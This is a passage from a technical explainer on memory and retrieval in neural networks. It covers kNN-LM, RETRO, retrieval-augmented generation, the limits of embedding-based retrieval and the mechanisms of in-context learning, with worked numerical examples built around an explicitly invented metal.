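To compute the share a(x, x_i), the network compares the new image's embedding with that of each stored example and applies a softmax to the similarities. If two stored pictures of cats receive shares of 0.5 and 0.3 and a stored picture of a dog receives 0.2, the prediction is 80% cat. Training adjusts only the embeddings, and adding a class takes one labelled picture.

How well this works depends heavily on the embeddings. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built a similar memory on top of image encoders whose weights stayed fixed, and gave it one example of each of five new classes. The memory worked the same way with each encoder, but it classified 91.6% of images correctly with DINOv2 and 74.1% with I-JEPA. Even with DINOv2, accuracy was only 51.6% when the memory had to tell 500 new classes apart, though guessing would have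 scored 0.2%.

### Neural Episodic Control

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A standard deep Q-network needs many small weight updates before one lucky move changes its behaviour much. Neural Episodic Control, which Pritzel and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, keeps a table for each action. Each key in the table is the embedding of a situation, such as an Atari screen, and its value is an estimate of the total reward that followed when the agent took that action.

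To estimate the value of an action, the agent finds the stored situations nearest to the present one and takes a weighted average of their values. Each weight is proportional to 1/(squared distance + δ), where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the two nearest situations have squared distances of 1 and 3 and led to rewards of 10 and 2. Ignoring δ, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate is 8. The agent adds new situations to the table as it meets them and moves the value of a familiar one towards the latest result.

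One good outcome can therefore affect the very next decision. On Atari games, the method learned much faster than other deep reinforcement-learning agents early in training, though the best of those caught up given enough experience. Gradient descent still trained the embedding network and made small adjustments to the table's stored keys and values.

### Hopfield networks and attention

Content lookup is older than any of these systems. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns in its connections and restores a whole pattern from a damaged one, much like the pattern completion that researchers attribute to the hippocampus. With d units it can reliably hold only about 0.14d random patterns. Later versions hold far more. The one that Ramsauer and colleagues presented in 2020, in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, updates its state as follows:

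new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The columns of X are the stored patterns, ξ is the cue, and β controls how strongly the closest pattern dominates. If the patterns are keys, the cue is a query, and β is 1/√d, then multiplying the result by a learned matrix to produce values gives exactly the attention formula. An attention head therefore carries out one step of pattern retrieval. If the stored patterns are well separated, one step is usually enough.

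Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with d. The proof assumes random patterns on a sphere whose radius grows with √d, a fixed β and a small allowed chance of failure. When patterns lie close together, the update can settle on their average instead of any one of them. "Store" here means that the network can retrieve each pattern from a cue without confusing it with the others. The theorem doesn't show that exponentially many patterns fit into a fixed space, since the network keeps each one in full as a column of X and its memory grows with every addition.

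The assumption about β matters for ordinary attention. If keys have 64 independent components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the query is identical to one key, that matching key scores about 8 after division by √64, and e⁸ is about 2,980. A wrong key's score has mean 0 and variance 1, and its exponential averages about 1.65. The matching key therefore gets about 64% of the attention among 1,000 wrong keys, but less than 2% among 100,000. Doubling β brings it back to about 92%. With the usual scaling, the number of random keys that attention can separate grows roughly as e^√d, which is slower than exponential growth in the number of components, d. Trained models can compensate by producing queries and keys of larger magnitude, which has the same effect as a larger β.

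### Predicting words from nearest neighbours

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a memory to a language model without training it further. Their system, kNN-LM, runs a finished model once over a collection of text. At each position it saves the model's internal vector for the preceding words as a key and the word that came next as the value. When predicting, it finds the k keys nearest to the vector for the current text and lets their words vote:

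p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−distance), summed over the neighbours whose word is y

It then mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose three neighbours lie at distances 1, 1 and 2 and are stored with the words Y, Y and Z. Y receives a total weight of 2e⁻¹ ≈ 0.736 and Z receives e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so p_kNN(Y) is 0.736/0.871, or about 0.84. If the model alone gives Y a probability of 0.02 and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 0.23, which is roughly eleven times the probability from the model alone.

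On WikiText-103, a benchmark of 103 million words of Wikipedia, the memory lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record at the time. Adding a cache of recent words from the test document took it to 15.79. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 16 means that it is as uncertain as if it had 16 equally likely options. The datastore held only text that the model had already trained on. In further tests, Khandelwal and colleagues varied the training text and the datastore separately:

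| Training text | Datastore | Test text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | None | Wikipedia | 19.59 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | None | Wikipedia | 15.17 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | None | Books | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | None | Books | 11.89 |

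Looking things up in the larger Wikipedia collection worked better than training on it. For books, a datastore helped a great deal, but training on books helped much more.

The memory helped most with names, facts and near-copies of earlier sentences. In one test passage, the model had to predict the word "development" after reading that a New Zealand rugby team had made "a significant impact on the". The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124. Many stored passages contained "impact on the", but the search put nearly all its weight on one about the same team and gave "development" a probability of 0.998.

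Memorising the same text in the weights helped much less. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly, which showed that the weights had room for the text. But this model generalised badly, and mixing its predictions with those of the original model improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

Not all of the improvement came from remembering. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) studied the case in which the datastore repeats the training text. Combining two of the model's internal vectors recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval, and approximate search worked better than exact search, perhaps because it discouraged overfitting. The WikiText-103 result is therefore weak evidence about recall. These findings are less relevant to the other tests in which the datastore added text the model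 had never seen.

### Searching from inside a transformer

The memory in kNN-LM affects only the final choice of word. *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) moved the search into one of the network's upper layers. As the model works through a document, that layer saves its keys and values instead of discarding them. For each new token, every attention head in the layer finds the 32 closest saved pairs, attends to them and blends the result with attention over the recent text. The layers above can then process what the search found.

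During training, gradients do not flow into the saved pairs. This makes a large memory practical because the system never has to recompute old entries, but the entries go stale as the weights that produced them change. Some models that trained with a large memory from the start did worse than models that began with a small one. Otherwise, keeping gradients out of the memory hurt performance surprisingly little. On a collection of books, 1,536 saved tokens in one layer gave a perplexity of 12.50, while extending the context of every layer from 512 to 2,048 tokens, with full gradients, gave 12.37. This task evidently did not require a fully trainable memory like the Neural Turing Machine's.

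On long web pages, a memory of 8,192 tokens reduced perplexity from 17.20 to 14.42. On mathematics papers, the gains continued up to 262,000 tokens, and a model with about 8,000 tokens of memory matched one with five times as many weights. Most of the improvement came from a small share of tokens, mainly rare names, citations and functions that the document had introduced long before. Wu and colleagues checked ten cases in which the model predicted the name of a lemma in a formal proof, and in eight it had looked up the body of that lemma. An existing model could also learn to use a memory. With 4% of the original training, it closed 85% of the gap to a model built with one.

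RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2021, searched a far larger collection of about 2 trillion tokens. It divides its text into chunks of 64 tokens and uses a separate encoder with fixed weights to compute an embedding for each one. The system uses this embedding to find similar chunks in the datastore, and fetches each match along with the text that followed it. The model attends to these passages through chunked cross-attention while predicting the next chunk, so the search never depends on words it has yet to predict. Searching once per chunk also takes much less computation than searching at every token, as kNN-LM does.

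RETRO had 7.5 billion weights, about one twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3, yet performed comparably on the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Part of RETRO's advantage came from test passages that also appeared in its datastore, but it still beat an ordinary transformer on passages that had little overlap with the datastore.

### What survives, and why text won

The most successful of these ideas is the soft lookup, which every attention layer performs, using the key-value cache as its store. Selective search of that cache has also lasted. Zhoubian and colleagues list MoBA (2025), which selects blocks of cached keys and values by their content, much as the Memorizing Transformer selected single pairs. They also list LM2 (2025), a transformer with dedicated memory slots. Many recurrent models with a fixed-size state use a step similar to erase-and-add, partly removing the old value for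 a key before writing a new one.

In 2024, Das and colleagues at IBM published Larimar, which returned to using a memory matrix, this time beside a language model. Larimar calculates each write by solving a least-squares problem, so it can store a new fact without a gradient step. Its developers reported that it made edits 8 to 10 times faster than competing methods. Researchers also still study the Differentiable Neural Computer. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) examines the phase in which it works on its memory, with no new input, before answering.

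Most working systems, however, store text and place it in the context, as retrieval-augmented generation does. An ordinary transformer can already look things up there, so it needs no new layers and no special training to make it use its memory. In an early sign of this, Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cache of recent words, which had helped LSTMs considerably, lowered their transformer's perplexity only from 18.65 to 18.27, perhaps because attention already did the same job.

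Text also takes less storage than vectors and is easier to move between models. Even with each key compressed to 64 bytes, kNN-LM needs about 180 gigabytes of keys for 3 billion tokens, while the text itself takes about 12 gigabytes at four characters per token. The keys work only with the model that produced them, and they no longer match it once it is retrained. People and other models can read the text immediately, including models that users can reach only through a company's interface, with no access to their internal vectors.

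Text in the context also passes through every layer, which matters when a question requires more than repeating that text. Suppose a kNN-LM datastore contains the sentence about Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The datastore should help the model complete "Zorvathine melts when cooled below". But if someone asks whether a Zorvathine vessel can hold liquid nitrogen, the next word of the stored sentence is not the answer, and a vote over next words cannot derive it. A model with the sentence in its context can combine it with the temperature of liquid nitrogen. However, this model must process the retrieved text before it answers, whereas a Memorizing Transformer reads keys and values that it has already computed.

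## How does retrieval bring stored text to a model?

A datastore can hold millions of passages, but only a few of them fit in a model's context or help with any one question. A retrieval-augmented system therefore searches the datastore before the model answers. If the search misses the right passage, the model answers without it.

### From document to answer

Suppose a laboratory's handbook has a page on Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Someone asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

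The system splits the handbook into passages in advance. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Cutting at a fixed length can separate a fact from its subject. If one passage ends with "Zorvathine is a silvery metal" and the next begins "It melts when cooled below −10 °C", the second passage contains the melting temperature without the name of the metal.

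An encoder network then converts each passage into an embedding, d, and the system stores these embeddings in an index. When the question arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector q of the same length. The system looks for the passages with the largest inner products:

score = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …

With embeddings of 768 numbers, scoring all 21 million passages would take about 16 billion multiplications per question. Lewis and colleagues instead used an approximate index, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search follows these links towards the best matches and skips most of the collection. This is much faster than scoring every passage, but it occasionally misses the best one.

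Many systems then rerank the results. They retrieve perhaps 100 candidates and run a slower model on each one together with the question. This reranker can compare the details of the two texts because it processes both at once, whereas the encoder had to compress the passage before seeing the question. The reranker is too slow to run on millions of passages, and it cannot recover a passage that the first search missed.

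Finally, the system copies the best passages into the context along with the question, and the model writes its answer. For example, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) put five passages before each question in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. To answer the question about the vessel, the model needs the passage on Zorvathine and another giving the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C. It can then work out that the vessel would melt.

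Errors at each step compound. Suppose the search finds each of the two passages with probability 0.9, and the model reads them correctly with probability 0.95. If these steps are independent, the share of right answers is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The system would succeed only 56% of the time on a question that needs five passages. In practice, failures are often related. If both searches fail on the same questions, the success rate for two passages rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

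A 90% success rate is realistic for a search. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The top ten results included a passage from an article that annotators had marked as evidence for 90% of claims, and the top result came from such an article for 71%.

### Keywords and embeddings

The older way to search is by keyword. BM25, the standard method, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. For a passage of average length, the formula is

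points for a word = rarity × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁)

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and k₁ is a constant. If k₁ is 0.9, one appearance multiplies the word's rarity by 1, two by 1.31 and ten by 1.74, so each further appearance adds less. A word has high rarity if few passages contain it. "Zorvathine" therefore counts for far more than "vessel", and BM25 easily finds the handbook page when the question includes the name.

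BM25 would work poorly for the question "Which metal turns liquid in the cold?", because it shares only the word "metal" with the stored fact. An embedding search can match "turns liquid" to "melts". But the word "Zorvathine" was not in any encoder's training data, and an encoder may place it close to the names of real metals.

Lewis and colleagues compared embedding search with BM25 in the same system. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the system answered 44.0% correctly with embedding search and 31.8% with BM25. The embedding model had already trained on questions from this set, which gave it an advantage. On FEVER, BM25 was slightly ahead at 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because its claims usually name specific people and things.

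### What the early systems trained

REALM, published in 2020, trained its retriever and language model together. The model learned to fill in missing words using retrieved text. Because this training changed the document encoder, REALM had to rebuild its index periodically.

Lewis and colleagues avoided this cost by freezing the document encoder and the index. They trained only the query encoder and the generator, a 400-million-weight model called BART. No labels told the system which passages to retrieve. It learned from the answers alone, by treating the choice of passage as uncertain and summing over the possibilities:

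p(answer) = Σ p(z) × p(answer | z)

The sum runs over the top 5 or 10 passages. The probability p(z) comes from applying a softmax to the search scores, and p(answer | z) is the probability that the generator gives the answer when passage z is in its context.

Training on this sum also adjusts the search. Suppose passages A and B each have p(z) = 0.5, and the right answer has a probability of 0.8 with A in the context and 0.2 with B. Given the right answer, the probability that A was the useful passage is 0.8. The gradient on A's score is this probability minus the original p(z), 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so training moves the query vector towards A and away from B. On Natural Questions, training the query encoder this way raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0%.

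That version of the system, RAG-Sequence, uses one passage at a time for a whole answer. Another version, RAG-Token, does the sum separately for each token, so different passages can supply different parts. Suppose an answer has two tokens. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 given passage A, and 0.1 and 0.9 given passage B, and both passages are equally likely. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token did better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts, but the two versions scored almost the same on Natural Questions.

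Atlas followed in 2022. According to Singh and colleagues, it performed well with only a few training examples, and its developers could update the retrieval side independently of the generator. In their own work, they froze the retriever and put all the passages into one context instead of summing over separate runs.

### Can one vector per passage be enough?

An embedding has to serve every question that anyone might ask about a passage. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on how many different results such a system can return. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages out of n, some query must return exactly that set, and that each wanted passage must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ. If all the vectors have length 1 and contain d numbers, then

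number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof compares the queries for two different sets. One query must score some passage i above some passage j by at least 2γ, and the other must score j above i by at least 2γ. This is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the queries do not overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them.

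With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, a retriever needs embeddings with at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair of passages, at least 52 for every set of ten, and at least 425 for every set of 100. Large embedding models have up to about 4,096 dimensions, and many search systems use fewer than 1,000 to save space.

The number of dimensions matters less than these figures suggest. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out from an older theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of passages if the gap in score can be arbitrarily small. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the bound in their first version, which required no gap, depends only on k, but they reply that vectors with such tiny gaps would need unlimited numerical precision.

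Larger gaps don't require many more dimensions either. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for nearly the largest possible gap. Going from a million passages to a billion multiplies log n by only 1.5.

The gap also has an upper limit that adding dimensions cannot raise. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, put this limit at about 1/√k for sets of k passages in a large collection. For sets of 100 the limit is 0.1, half the gap of 0.2 that γ = 0.1 requires, so no embedding of any size could return every set of 100 passages with a gap that wide. No real system needs to return every possible set, though.

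### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real embedding models. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, which contains 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A small version of the test uses only those 46 profiles.

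The table shows recall, the share of the right profiles that appear among the top results. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage.

| Method | Full LIMIT, top 2 | Full LIMIT, top 100 | Small LIMIT, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
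| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The single-vector models did very badly on a task that a person could do with a text search. Weller and colleagues attributed this to the limited number of dimensions, and recall rose with the length of the vectors. But the models in the table have thousands of dimensions, while Weller and colleagues' own bound requires only three to separate 1,000 pairs with γ = 0.1, and S and colleagues note that five are enough if a gap of any size is acceptable.

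The difficulty seems to be learning the right vectors. Weller and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust vectors directly, without any text, so that they would represent every pair of items in a collection. With 20 dimensions this worked only up to about 120 items, although five dimensions are enough in principle for any number. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded with far fewer dimensions by changing the error function that training minimises.

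Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the stored passage vectors fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best query vector they could find for each question. These vectors gave recall above 95% on nearly all of the 20 datasets, while trained query encoders rarely passed 50%. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning to match with a passage, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder had a recall of 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones.

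These results show that good query vectors exist, but vectors calculated using the right answers may be impossible for any encoder to predict from the question alone. The fine-tuning may also have been too limited, since each BRIGHT category had only 53 to 135 training questions. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which a small network could encode every query perfectly, but methods that learn only from averages over the data would need exponentially many steps to find that network. They caution that real searches may not resemble this task.

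Fine-tuning on LIMIT has had mixed results. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about other attributes, and its recall in the top ten reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues used a random split of a LIMIT-style dataset and raised top-ten recall from about 1% to 40%. Like other weight updates, however, this fine-tuning made the model worse elsewhere. Its recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, fell by more than 40%.

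### Ways around the limit

BM25 does well on LIMIT because the questions and profiles use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the profiles in LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

Weller and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reranker on the small version, giving it all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. But on the full version, a reranker given Promptriever's top 100 results could find at most 18.9% of the right profiles, because the rest are not among those results.

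Multi-vector models improve the first search. They compare every token of the question with every token of the passage:

score = Σ over question tokens of the largest q · p among the passage's tokens

In a multi-vector model, the token for "quokkas" can match one word in a long list, whereas a single-vector model has to blend the whole list into one vector. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, a multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right profiles for new questions in Wikum and colleagues' tests. A single-vector Qwen3 model found 6.8%. S and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced their multi-vector model's recall on MS MARCO by only about 1%.

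Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that training alone does not explain the advantage of multi-vector models. They considered searches with several conditions, each of which a product can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and waterproof or insulated". In a multi-vector score, taking the largest match acts as "or" and adding up the matches acts as "and", so a product gets the full score only if it meets every condition. For one family of such searches, the number of dimensions single vectors need grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the multi-vector version grows only polynomially. On a shopping benchmark built from this idea, multi-vector models still scored about twice as high as single-vector models after both were fine-tuned.

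Multi-vector search needs more storage, because a passage of 130 tokens has 130 vectors instead of one, and comparing them takes longer. *NeoMME* (2026) describes methods that merge or compress the vectors, and cautions that results on artificial benchmarks do not show that multi-vector search is better for every task.

Retrieval also gets harder as a collection grows, because every irrelevant passage has a small chance of outscoring the right one. If that chance is one in 100,000, then on average ten out of a million irrelevant passages will outscore it. When S and colleagues added a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, a single-vector model's recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%.

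### Distracting and conflicting passages

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also brings in more irrelevant text. In the original system, RAG-Sequence kept improving at question answering as Lewis and colleagues added passages, while RAG-Token performed best with ten. Both versions ran the generator on each passage separately, so a passage with a low search score had little influence on the answer. When a system puts all the passages into one context, search scores no longer limit each passage's influence this way, and the model itself has to ignore the irrelevant ones.

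A retrieved passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. Lewis and colleagues tested a mild form of this by swapping the index the model searches. They chose 82 political offices that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each one, once with Wikipedia from each date.

| Wikipedia index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
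|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the change in the answers came from the index. Some of the 12% may also have come from the retrieved text, since articles often mention earlier office-holders. The model that O'Neill and colleagues tested likewise usually followed its prompt on Zorvathine and similar facts. But the supplied text was relevant and mostly correct in both experiments, so the results do not show how a model behaves when a retrieved passage is wrong and the model's weights are right.

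A model can also use knowledge in its weights when the search fails. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the original RAG system was still right 11.8% of the time. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the search worked, and the retrieved passages may not support it.

### Letting the model search

A single search often fails when a question doesn't contain the words needed to find its answer. Suppose someone asks whether the laboratory's storage tank can hold liquid nitrogen. The answer depends on two facts in different parts of the handbook, that the tank is made of a metal called Zorvathine and that Zorvathine melts in the cold. The system can search for Zorvathine only after it has found out what the tank is made of.

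Newer systems let the model write its own searches, read the results and decide whether to search again. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, describe Search-R1, which trains a model to do this by reinforcement learning. The model alternates between reasoning and searching, and receives a reward based on its final answer. Training skips the tokens in the search results, so the model learns to write queries and use the results without learning to reproduce them. A related method, WebSailor, trains models for BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions that each combine many conditions.

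Repeated searching can reduce the compounding of errors. If the model gets two independent attempts at each passage, the chance of finding it rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the share of right answers in the earlier example rises from 0.77 to

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

This assumes that the model detects when a search has failed and that the next search, if it fails too, does so for unrelated reasons. Rewording the query can often meet the second condition. If a keyword search for "glasses" finds nothing, the model can try "spectacles". But if the encoder handles a whole type of question badly, as single-vector encoders do on LIMIT, rewording may not help. Each extra search also takes time and adds text that could mislead the model.

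Results from 2026 suggest that a model running its own searches can't fully make up for a weak retriever by searching again. Agarwal and colleagues report that multi-vector models lead on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for this kind of search. *EigenLI* (2026) gives the example of Reason-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model that beat much larger single-vector models on the benchmark.

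## How does a model learn from its context, and where does that fail?

After a search has copied a passage into the context, the model still has to use it. In-context learning covers two abilities. A model can recall a fact stated in the context, such as the melting point of the invented metal Zorvathine. It can also infer a task from examples. Given a few reviews already sorted into good and bad, for instance, it can sort new ones the same way.

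### Facts and tasks in GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated both abilities with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt usually held 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The facts came from its weights in all three cases, so the examples presumably helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

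Another test needed both abilities at once. GPT-3 had to use the meaning of a new word, stated once, and infer from examples that the task was to write a sentence with it. The prompt gave a few invented words, each with a definition and a sentence that used it, and then defined a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration. GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a Burringo, kept in the garage, that a father drives to work.

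Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in its prompt or recognised a task it had already learned in training. They expected the answer to vary by task. For example, GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it could not have learned the meaning of a newly invented word then.

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism is a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. It uses two attention heads, each a separate lookup with its own queries, keys and values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example A B C A B, where the next token should be C.

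| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token | none | A | B | C | A |

In an early layer, a previous-token head adds the information in the bottom row to the vector at each position. In a later layer, an induction head at position 5 has a query for "preceded by B". Only position 3 matches, so the head attends there, copies the token C and raises its probability as the next token.

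The weights store this matching procedure rather than a table of word pairs, so the procedure also works on tokens that never appeared together in training. If "Zorvathine melts" appears once in the context, the circuit makes "melts" more likely after the next "Zorvathine".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as this measure improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was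 only correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on synthetic sequences when researchers disabled their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights also got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

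Few-shot tasks seem to depend on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. They found these heads by recording each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserting it into prompts with shuffled labels, and measuring how much this restored the correct answer.

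Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads still worked. Disabling function-vector heads hurt it badly. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, so the two papers disagreed partly because they measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but they never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

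### A lookup by meaning

An induction head that matches exact tokens cannot label a new sentence. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights label new sentences. A typical prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar", then ends with an unlabelled sentence.

In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence into the vector at the label that follows it. The class then acts as a key and the label as its value. At the end of the prompt, about ninety later heads compare the class of the new sentence with these keys and copy the matching labels. Gao and Gao describe the later heads as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. Other heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

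To test this account, they moved internal vectors between nearly identical prompts. Swapping the labels throughout a prompt reversed the answer. In Qwen3-4B, 86% of this effect passed through the values at the label positions in nine of the upper layers. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class cut the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18, and most of this effect passed through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

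This is strong causal evidence for one kind of task, with two labels and at most twelve examples. It also supports Olsson and colleagues' earlier suggestion that larger models use an approximate form of the copying circuit.

### Implicit gradient descent

Another proposal is that the model trains a small temporary model inside its activations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer without a softmax can do this.

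Suppose the context gives N examples, each an input vector x_i with a numerical answer y_i, and asks for the answer to a new input x. A linear model predicts w·x. If w starts at zero, one gradient step on the average squared error, with learning rate η, gives

w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i

and so the prediction is

w·x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

Attention without the softmax computes the same sum, with the example inputs as keys, their answers as values and the new input as the query. If the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, the new input is (1, 1) and η is 2, the prediction is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, which matches the rule "twice the first number plus three times the second". One step is enough here because the two example inputs are orthogonal. The temporary weights w exist only in the activations, and the network's own weights do not change.

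Training can find this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random problems of this kind, its error matched that of one gradient step, and its predictions were almost identical to that step's. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected this mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in general.

The match is less exact in realistic conditions. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) notes that it is exact only without the softmax that ordinary attention uses. Language models also let each token attend only to earlier ones. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this restriction turns the construction into gradient descent on one example at a time with a step size that never shrinks, which may not reach the best solution.

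Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that showing some transformer can learn this way does not show that language models do. The researchers who found a match with gradient descent had trained their networks on sequences of examples and answers, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The construction also needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the matrices in LLaMA-7B are far less sparse.

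Shen and colleagues also argued that the order of examples changes a language model's answers but does not affect gradient descent on the whole set at once. This is a weaker objection, because gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order. But they also found that examples in the prompt changed LLaMA-7B's output differently than actual gradient descent did.

An earlier study reported that examples in a prompt change a real language model's activations much as fine-tuning does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which cannot learn in context. On a corrected measure, where 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18.

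They also noted that fine-tuning changes an early layer in a way that depends on the layers after it, while in-context learning passes information only forwards. A version of gradient descent without this backward dependence matched in-context learning better, though its average score was still only 0.17. Implicit gradient descent is therefore well established for small networks trained on regression problems, but not for language models.

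### Bayesian task inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the training text. To predict the next word of a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. A few-shot prompt may use the same ability:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the tasks the model learned in training. In one example, the prompt contains the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although "a physicist" would also be true.

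Suppose a model initially gives the task "state the nationality" a probability of 0.2 and the task "state the occupation" 0.8, and each example is five times as likely under the nationality task. The probability of the nationality task rises to 0.56 after one example, 0.86 after two and 0.97 after three. On this account, the examples select a task that the model already knows.

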